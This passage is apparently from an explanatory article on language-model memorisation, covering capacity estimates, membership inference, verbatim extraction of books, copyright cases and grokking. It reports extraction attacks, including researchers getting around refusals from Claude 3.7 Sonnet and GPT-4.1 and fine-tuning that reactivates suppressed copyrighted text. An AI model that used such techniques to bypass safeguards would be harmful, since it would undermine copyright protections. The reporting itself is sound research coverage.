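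Useless text in the training data can reduce capacity much more. With seven tokens of junk for every useful token, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures. The loss shrank to a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures. It also shrank to a factor of 2 when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of each useful text, much as a web address might mark a reliable source. Much of the text in real corpora contains few facts, so models probably store rare facts less efficiently than the 2-bit figure suggests.

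*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The estimates agree fairly well for such different methods, but how much real knowledge those bits represent is much less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the difference between 100 and 1,000 exposures explains only a factor of two. The rest of the gap presumably comes from what each group counts as a fact and how many bits they assign to it.

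### Why the corpus can't fit but a library can

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is an average of about 0.002 bits per training token.

Suppose a model with a good general knowledge of language still needs 2.5 bits to encode the average token, a reasonable assumption given that the much older GPT-1 needed about 4.2. The whole corpus would then take 37.5 trillion bits, about 1,300 times the model's capacity. No model of this size could store all of its training text unless the capacity estimate is too low by a factor of about 1,000.

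But the same 28.8 billion bits would be enough for about 11.5 billion tokens of text. If a book has 115,000 tokens, that is about 100,000 books. Less generous assumptions still leave room for a large library:

| Capacity (bits per parameter) | Cost of text (bits per token) | Tokens that would fit | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.5 | 11.5 billion | 100,000 |
| 3.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 billion | 60,000 |
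| 2 | 2.5 | 6.4 billion | 56,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 billion | 28,000 |

These numbers are closer to upper limits than to predictions. The weights must also hold general knowledge of language, without which storing the text would take far more than 2.5 bits per token. The calculation also assumes that a figure measured on models of at most 20 million parameters holds for a model 400 times as large. Capacity grew smoothly with size in the small models, but Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other datasets, model designs or training methods.

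The average of 0.002 bits per token also doesn't show how much of any particular text is stored. The model may store almost nothing of a passage that appears once, while a passage that appears in thousands of documents can take up enough capacity to be stored in full. Researchers have extracted pieces of copyrighted books from models whose weights are public. Cooper and Grimmelmann warn against summing up a model's memorisation in a single number, such as 1% of its training data, partly because the result varies so much with the model and the method of measurement.

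Morris and colleagues' figure of around 7 terabytes for the 15 trillion tokens needs a correction, or at least an explanation, because it comes to only 3.7 bits per token. A token of English averages roughly four characters, and each character normally takes one byte (8 bits), so the plain text would take up about 60 terabytes. Seven terabytes would be plausible for compressed text, but Morris and colleagues don't say they mean this. The file size doesn't affect the estimate of 0.002 bits per token, which is based on the number of tokens.

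### When the training text no longer fits

Random strings contain no patterns for a model to learn once its capacity is full. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with real text, which does contain patterns, from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They cut the pages into sequences of 64 tokens, then removed duplicates again because the cutting had made 1–2% of the sequences identical.

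Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the dataset until the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell. The loss on held-out text got worse as the dataset approached that capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This is an example of double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the size of the model changes relative to the amount of data.

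The rise probably happens because a model with room for every example can lower its training loss by storing accidental details, which lead to confident predictions that are often wrong for new text. When the examples no longer fit, the model can lower its loss further only by using the same weights for many texts, which favours patterns that the texts share. Morris and colleagues offer this second part of the explanation as one theory. The timing supports it, since the turn came when the information in the dataset exceeded the capacity they had measured separately on random strings. They call the start of this improvement "grokking", although that word usually means a delayed jump in held-out accuracy within a single training run.

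Morris and colleagues also tested extraction by giving models the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checking whether they completed the rest exactly. Models trained on very small sets completed every training sequence. The share fell as the training sets grew, but it never reached zero. The researchers then ran the same test on 10,000 sequences that the models had not trained on. Models trained on the largest sets completed almost the same share of these as of their training sequences. Some web text is apparently predictable enough for a model to complete it exactly without having seen it. The researchers conclude that generalisation explains all the successful extractions from the models with the largest training sets.

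This is good evidence that an exact match doesn't prove storage, but it applies to text without duplicates, and real training sets such as Olmo 3's still contain repeated text. The averages could also be equal even if a few stored sequences were mixed in with many predictable ones.

Another of Morris and colleagues' experiments shows how unevenly a model can store text. They trained a model of 20 million parameters on more English web text than it could hold, and the data accidentally included a few sequences in other languages. Among the 20 most memorised sequences, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token. Patterns learned from English are little help in predicting Japanese, so storing a Japanese sequence lowers the loss more than storing an ordinary English sentence would.

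### Detecting whether a text was in the training data

A model can hold some information about a text without being able to reproduce it. Membership inference tries to detect this by working out whether the text was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and guesses that the text was in the data if the loss is below some cutoff.

Morris and colleagues found that this works well when the dataset is small relative to the model, and steadily worse as the dataset grows. They measured success with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 matches guessing in their setup. In some cases the score was 0.97 even though the model reproduced none of its training sequences.

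They fitted a curve to these results, with the score depending on the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity, and used it to predict the scores of larger models:

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 125 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 125 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
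| 1.5 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The predictions are good at both ends and poorer in the middle, where the curve is steepest. (The published formula divides capacity by dataset size, which with the fitted constants would make detection easier as the dataset grows. The ratio is evidently upside down, because inverting it gives the pattern in the table.)

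If these sequences also had 64 tokens each, the last row corresponds to about 7 training tokens per parameter, and detection there was already close to guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens had about 1,900 per parameter. Morris and colleagues conclude that a test based on loss can't work for the average text in a modern model's training data. As with capacity, we can learn little from an average about texts that appear many times.

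Loss alone is a crude signal of whether a model trained on a text, because some texts are easy to predict either way. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method that corrects for this by comparing the model's loss on a text with the losses of other models, some of which trained on the text and some of which didn't. The method is close to the idea behind counterfactual memorisation and takes a similarly large amount of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

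The score is the probability that the method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models trained for one pass over 20 tokens per parameter, the score stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. A model with 44 million parameters scored 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset but 0.744 after two passes over half of it, though both runs processed the same number of tokens. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect than texts from early on, which suggests that later updates partly overwrite what a model has stored.

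Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that the method ranked as most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million parameters, and 713 of them were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Even for the most extractable of the 713, this probability was about 1 in 100,000, so someone would need around 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the passage at least once. Training on these texts had changed the weights enough for Hayes and colleagues to detect it, even though the model could not practically reproduce them.

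## How much training text do models reproduce word for word?

Models reproduce very little of their training text word for word, even when researchers try hard to extract it. The exceptions are a few famous books, which some models can reproduce almost in full.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and eleven co-authors had GPT-2 generate 1,800 candidate passages and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text, including people's contact details, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication. Carlini and colleagues later found that the share of text a model reproduces rises log-linearly with model size, the number of copies in the training data, and prompt length. Each doubling of the number of copies, for example, adds about the same amount to that share. They also found that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, had memorised at least 1% of its training corpus. In November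 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text at 150 times its normal rate, although its post-training had made it converse instead of continuing documents.

These studies measured recall across a whole corpus. More recent work asks how much of a particular book a particular model can reproduce.

### Books in open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate the exact probability it gives to a passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this for 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used as training data. The team picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta.

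They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they used the same measure as Hayes and colleagues, the probability that the model continues the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. This cutoff is stricter than it looks, because a model must give the correct token a typical probability of about 87% fifty times in a row to reach it.

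Predictable prose might pass this test without having been memorized, so the team also ran it on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for its Llama 3.1 models. The only passages that counted as extracted were copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of the novels, all the remaining passages had less than a trillionth of the cutoff probability.

The results vary greatly between books and between models. The table shows the share of each book that the models could reproduce in 50-token pieces, at three stricter cutoffs. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

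| Model | Book | At least 1% probability | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
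| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both novels. Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Models also reproduce more text when given longer prompts. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The gains shrink as prompts get longer, and some passages never become extractable.

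Given only the first few words of the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of a 304-page *Harry Potter* book in a test by Cooper and colleagues. Their program supplied the chapter headings, and the model generated the rest. This is harder than reproducing a book in short pieces, with a new piece of the original as each prompt. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics. The team calls this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the other books they tested.

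### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because users can't see the probabilities, and developers train the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage from a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the team had to get around initial refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

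The researchers counted only long matches, in the same order as in the book. They joined matching stretches separated by a few words and discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
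| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

For comparison, the longest string that Nasr and colleagues had extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or several hundred words.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue even its opening. They also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3.

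The table can't be used to rank the models, because each figure comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. The team mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so the 13 books aren't a random sample. Even so, most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of each of four books: the *Harry Potter* novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

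A small percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words. These all come from the first chapter because the model then refused to continue, so the figure doesn't show how much of the later chapters it had memorised.

A model can reproduce a book's content without its wording. In its attempt at *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 produced pages with the right characters and events, but no passage was long enough and close enough to the original to count as reproduced, so it scored 0%. Ahmed and colleagues saw text like this from all four models but didn't measure how common it was.

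### Text that appears after fine-tuning

When a model refuses to reproduce a text, post-training may have removed the stored text or only stopped the model from producing it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that the text remains. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. Before any extra training, the longest matching stretch in GPT-4o's output was no more than 26 words. After the team fine-tuned the models on other books, some matching stretches exceeded 460 words, even though the prompts, unlike those in earlier tests, didn't quote the opening of the passage.

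The fine-tuning data can't have supplied this text. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce passages by more than 30 other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect, while training on machine-written stories led models to reproduce very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text stored during pre-training.

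Llama 3.1 405B allowed a more direct check because Meta published both the base model and a post-trained version. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book by the study's measure. Post-training cut the figure to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami's writing raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. A test of a finished chatbot can therefore miss much of what its weights contain.

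Liu and colleagues count any stretch of at least five matching words and pool 100 attempts per passage, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on another, the average coverage was 48.5%. About three quarters of that coverage came from stretches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of it, or less than 3% of the average book, came from stretches of 50 words or more.

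Chance matches can't explain the whole increase, because GPT-4o covered only 7.4% before fine-tuning and two further controls showed that the level expected by chance was well below the main results. But the long passages are much better evidence of recall, and they make up most of the text of some books. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of at least 50 words.

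### Recall in everyday conversations

Extraction studies deliberately try to make models reproduce text, which few users do, so they reveal little about how often copying happens by accident. Press coverage has given the rate for ChatGPT as 0.00012%. That figure comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief filed on 4 September 2026 in its dispute with the *New York Times* and other news publishers. An expert working for OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 1.2 per million.

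The expert looked only for works named in the lawsuit, so his figure leaves out copied song lyrics, novels, program code and articles from other newspapers. Most users also weren't asking about the articles in the lawsuit. The figure therefore estimates how often ChatGPT users receive these publishers' text, not how much text the weights hold.

OpenAI reports that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the *Times* and the Daily News group to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Intercept figure would be less than half a conversation out of 20 million, so that expert must have used a larger total or counted something else. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI cites from these analyses were 29 and 43 words long.

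MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, in the parallel case brought by book authors, that at most 0.00007% of conversations contain copied text, typically a few dozen words.

In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the New York Times asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations because the company had failed to preserve other logs. It argues that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and copying of the publishers' work. Some of that alleged copying involves articles that ChatGPT fetched from the web during a conversation, which requires no memorisation.

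According to a letter to the court from OpenAI (2025), the publishers and their expert had earlier expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample to contain relevant material. This estimate is also higher than the later counts, but it doesn't contradict them because relevant material includes more than verbatim copying.

Even a tiny rate of copying can produce many cases across billions of conversations. Tobitt (2025), in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*, reported that the sample was less than 0.05% of the conversations OpenAI had stored, which implies a total of more than 40 billion. If the rate of 1.2 per million held for all of them, at least 48,000 conversations would contain text copied from these publishers.

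OpenAI's brief also gives the company's account of deliberate tests by both sides. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen works and found no verbatim copying in over 68,000 outputs. When he tried harder to extract 19 works, he recovered 2.3% of their content on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, as well as models that the public can't access. They recovered text from fewer than 2.6% of the works tested, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works.

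In January 2024, OpenAI called word-for-word copying a "rare bug" (Fortune, 2024). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force such copying. "Rare" fits the low rates in ordinary use, but "bug" is less apt because training a model to predict the next token normally makes it store text that appears often.

### Why models recall some texts and not others

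Repetition explains much of the difference between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. Fans, reviewers and teachers quote popular books all over the web, so a model may train on the same sentences many times even if the developer includes the book only once. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and the share of its text that models reproduced.

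The seven largest models in Cooper and colleagues' study all memorised the same two regions of the novel *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Microsoft didn't train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. The model could still reproduce parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but only where Coates quotes well-known texts such as the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

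News articles show the same pattern. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) reports that text duplicated many times in the training data was easier to extract from models, while other *New York Times* articles remained very hard to extract.

Web quotations probably can't account for the longest passages. Liu and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two web collections totaling over 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had trained on complete books. Only about 13% were still missing when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, which weakens this evidence. But complete copies were readily available, since 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection.

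Repetition and model size don't fully explain how much text a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions generally memorised more than older ones, even though Meta trained all of them on Books3. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to choices in training, but developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell which choices matter most.

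### What developers can do about it

Deduplicating training data is already standard practice and reduces word-for-word recall, but it leaves many copies of widely quoted lines. According to PPC Land, a draft expert report for the Council of Europe warns that deduplication also gives outsiders new ways to infer what was in the training data. The same report, PPC Land says, calls output filters ineffective against memorised text.

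Developers could also change the loss that training minimises. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained models with a mixture of the usual loss and a version based on sharper, more confident probabilities. One setting controlled the mixture, while the model design and the rest of the training stayed the same. As they increased this setting, the models became steadily more accurate on examples they had trained on, while their accuracy on new examples stayed about the same. The effect was stronger in larger models, and frequent sequences were easier to memorise.

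More recall therefore doesn't have to make a model worse on new material, at least on the five benchmarks tested. It didn't improve results on them either, which suggests that some recall is unnecessary. However, the experiment raised recall above the level of ordinary training, so it doesn't show how far a developer could reduce it.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let $A$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $W$ of possible final weights,

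$$P(A(D) \in W) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in W) + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, training with or without the example leads to nearly the same distribution of models, so no one can learn much about that example from the weights. The training program caps how much each example can contribute to an update, then adds random noise. The noise tends to hide changes that would help with only one passage, but not those that help with thousands.

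Differential privacy's guarantee, like counterfactual memorisation, concerns one example at a time, so it weakens for repeated text. The limit on the combined influence of 1,000 copies is far looser than the limit for one. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to protecting a private person's details than to preventing a model from reproducing a bestseller.

Developers often apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the pre-training data unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy throughout pre-training. Its developers acknowledge that it is still less useful than models trained without differential privacy.

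*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) suggests how much accuracy models lose when trained with differential privacy. It measured the share of factual claims in each model's output that were correct. On questions about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, averaged 51.9%. On science, the scores were 39.5% and 50.4%, which put VaultGemma only slightly above the much older GPT-2, at 39.1%.

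Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma trained on the data mixture for Gemma 2, an earlier series, and so the two Google models differ in other ways too. But differential privacy should cause some loss of factual accuracy. It limits how much a few documents can influence the weights, and a model can't learn a fact that appears in only a few documents unless those documents have a noticeable influence.

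### Do the weights contain copies?

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models hold no copies of their training data, and Google made a similar statement. Liu and colleagues say their results contradict such claims. The evidence supports them for some models and some books, because a model that can write out a novel from its first few words must have the novel's wording encoded in its weights. The companies' statements are more accurate for the great majority of training text.

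Whether encoded wording is a "copy" is partly a legal question. US copyright law defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work fits this definition. Grimmelmann writes on his blog, The Laboratorium (2024), that memorisation happens during training and a copied output is only a symptom of it, so on this view the model is a copy even if no user ever sees the text. He also stresses that much of what these models do is generalise rather than memorise.

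A German court took a similar position in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics and held that memorisation fixes a work in a model's parameters, according to PPC Land. It also rejected the argument that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. In July 2026, the same chamber ruled against Suno, an AI music company.

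A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion doesn't store its training data. The rulings concern different models and evidence, so both could be right about the facts. Haviv (2026) points out that the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the London court on expert witnesses, and that the relationship between memorisation and legal copying remains unclear. Liu and colleagues think the London court might have decided otherwise if it had seen proof that the weights retained copies.

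American courts have so far focused on whether training is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025, two federal judges ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta on this point, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that the writers who sued in both cases had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. By September 2026, according to PPC Land, no appeal court had decided whether a model that can reproduce a work contains it.

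Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of *Harry Potter* under copyright law, meaning a new work that incorporates a substantial part of an existing one. Fair use might protect a company that keeps such a model on its own servers and prevents it from outputting copied text. That defence is harder to make for an open-weight model, because each download could count as distributing another copy of the book. US courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies.

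The same findings make it difficult for authors to sue together. A class action requires members to have broadly the same claim, but a model may have memorised one author's novel and almost nothing of another's. Cooper and colleagues found large differences even between books by the same author, such as Coates, who was among those suing Meta.

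## Why does training produce general rules in some cases and stored examples in others?

The same training process led Llama 3.1 70B to store nearly all of *1984* but little of the wording of most other books. Repetition explains part of this difference. Experiments on small networks, where researchers control all the data, reveal some other causes.

### The same network can do either

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". No rule connects these labels to the photographs. Networks that normally learn to classify new photographs still reached a perfect score on the training set, with no change to the training settings. They were wrong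 on 90% of new photographs, the same as random guessing among ten categories.

The networks fitted images of pure noise even faster than real photographs with random labels, probably because two noise images differ more than two photographs of frogs do. A network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so it takes more training to store different labels for similar photographs.

Some neural networks can fit random labels, yet still do well on new examples when trained on real labels. Classical learning theory doesn't explain this, because it attributed generalisation to a model's limits. A model that can express only simple relationships can't fit random labels, so a good score on its training data must reflect a real pattern. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the original experiments showed that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting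 noise, didn't explain the results either. It could improve performance on new data, but it was neither necessary nor enough by itself.

We therefore can't tell what a network will learn from a given dataset just by knowing that it can memorise. For the same reason, the estimate that a large model has room for thousands of books is not evidence that it stores them.

Storing and generalising can also happen together. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were pre-trained on randomly labelled photographs and then fine-tuned on new ones. Depending on the settings, pre-training could help, because the network learned properties of the photographs themselves, or hurt, because its later layers had become specialised in the random labels.

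### Memorising first and finding the rule later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock, where seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. They trained each network on part of the table of answers and tested it on the rest. In one case, division with the numbers 0 to 96, the network got nearly every training example right within about 1,000 updates, but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out examples. This delayed jump, called grokking, took more training to appear when the training set was smaller.

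In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. The network added numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. It turned each number into an angle and used trigonometry to add the angles.

A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two standard identities:

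$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 8 + 7, the cosine is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with this cosine and sine is 90°, which is three o'clock. Wrapping past twelve needs no extra step, because the sum of the two angles, 450°, has the same cosine and sine as 90°.

The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is a small margin. The network therefore does the calculation several times, with a different angle per hour each time, and adds the scores. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such versions, but two are enough to show the benefit:

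| Possible answer to 8 + 7 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The team also traced how this method developed. At first the network fitted its training examples by storing the answers, without using the angle calculation. The calculation then grew gradually in the weights while accuracy on held-out examples stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when the stored answers faded.

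The stored answers faded because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) summarises an explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023). A network memorises quickly, but weight decay slowly shifts it towards a general rule because the rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking outside arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They link it to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit the training data well, but good results on new data require weights within a narrower range. A long delay can therefore come from how researchers set up the training as well as from the difficulty of the rule.

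### A race between two processes

Song and Ye asked why some networks memorise before they generalise while others learn the rule immediately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed limit. For each size, they measured how long a model took to reach 99% accuracy on held-out problems and how long it took to fit random answers containing as many bits of information as the real training set. Random answers follow no rule, so the second time measures memorisation alone.

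The smallest models failed to learn the task. Somewhat larger models began to do well on training and held-out problems at about the same time. Models larger than those memorised the training problems first and generalised later.

Having enough capacity to store the answers does not always lead to grokking. Song and Ye found that transformers with more than enough capacity often still generalised without any delay. For the numbers 0 to 112, half the division table has 6,328 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or 43,000 bits in total. Song and Ye's transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, much less than the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found in a different setup, so a model would need about 55,000 parameters to store this training set.

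Learning speed was a better predictor of when grokking would occur, as it began at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking started in models about 32% smaller than predicted.

Larger models memorise a given dataset faster because it takes up a smaller share of their capacity. A dataset that fills 10% of a model's capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, and one that fills half takes about 3,100, according to one of Song and Ye's fitted curves. Their second curve gives about 14 and 6,800 passes, so the steep increase is more reliable than the exact numbers.

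A larger range of numbers means a larger table, which takes longer to memorise. The curves therefore also led to the prediction that no model of any size should grok consistently above a range of about 168. This was roughly right. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking above that limit, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

I find this account more useful than one based on capacity alone, but it comes from tiny models and a narrow family of tasks. The size at which grokking begins also has to be recalibrated for each training setup. And Song and Ye couldn't measure generalisation separately from memorisation, because a model may memorise some answers while it is learning the rule.

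### When storing examples improves accuracy

In these arithmetic tasks, learning the rule works better than storing the answers. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that on other data, a model must memorise to be as accurate as possible. Many datasets have a long tail, a large number of rare cases that together make up a substantial share of the data.

Suppose 10% of bird photographs show rare species, and there are 1,000 such species, all equally common. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, each rare species appears once on average, and about 368 of them appear exactly once. The single photograph of a species might have the wrong label, and there is no second photograph to check it against. But a model that ignores all these single examples as possible noise may misclassify every future photograph of those 368 species, which make up about 3.7% of all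 bird photographs. If most of the labels are right, storing the examples makes the model more accurate.

This argument applies only where no general rule covers the rare cases, and a model needs to store only enough to recognise the species, not whole photographs. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved a stronger result for some simplified prediction tasks, where any sufficiently accurate model must retain almost all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. Their result shows that extensive memorisation can be necessary, but not that ordinary text requires it. Morris and colleagues credit this work with the first statistical version of their definition of unintended memorisation.

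Text contains many facts that no rule can supply, such as people's birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues estimated how often a base model will make such facts up. The share of facts missing from the training data is hard to measure directly, but the share that appear exactly once is a good estimate of it. In the bird example, both numbers are 368. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Finding a better pattern can't prevent these errors, though a model can avoid them by declining to answer.

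Even a birthday that appears once in the training data may not be memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to each fact to store it efficiently. Memorisation is therefore least reliable for rare facts, which depend on it most.

### Rules that come and go in language models

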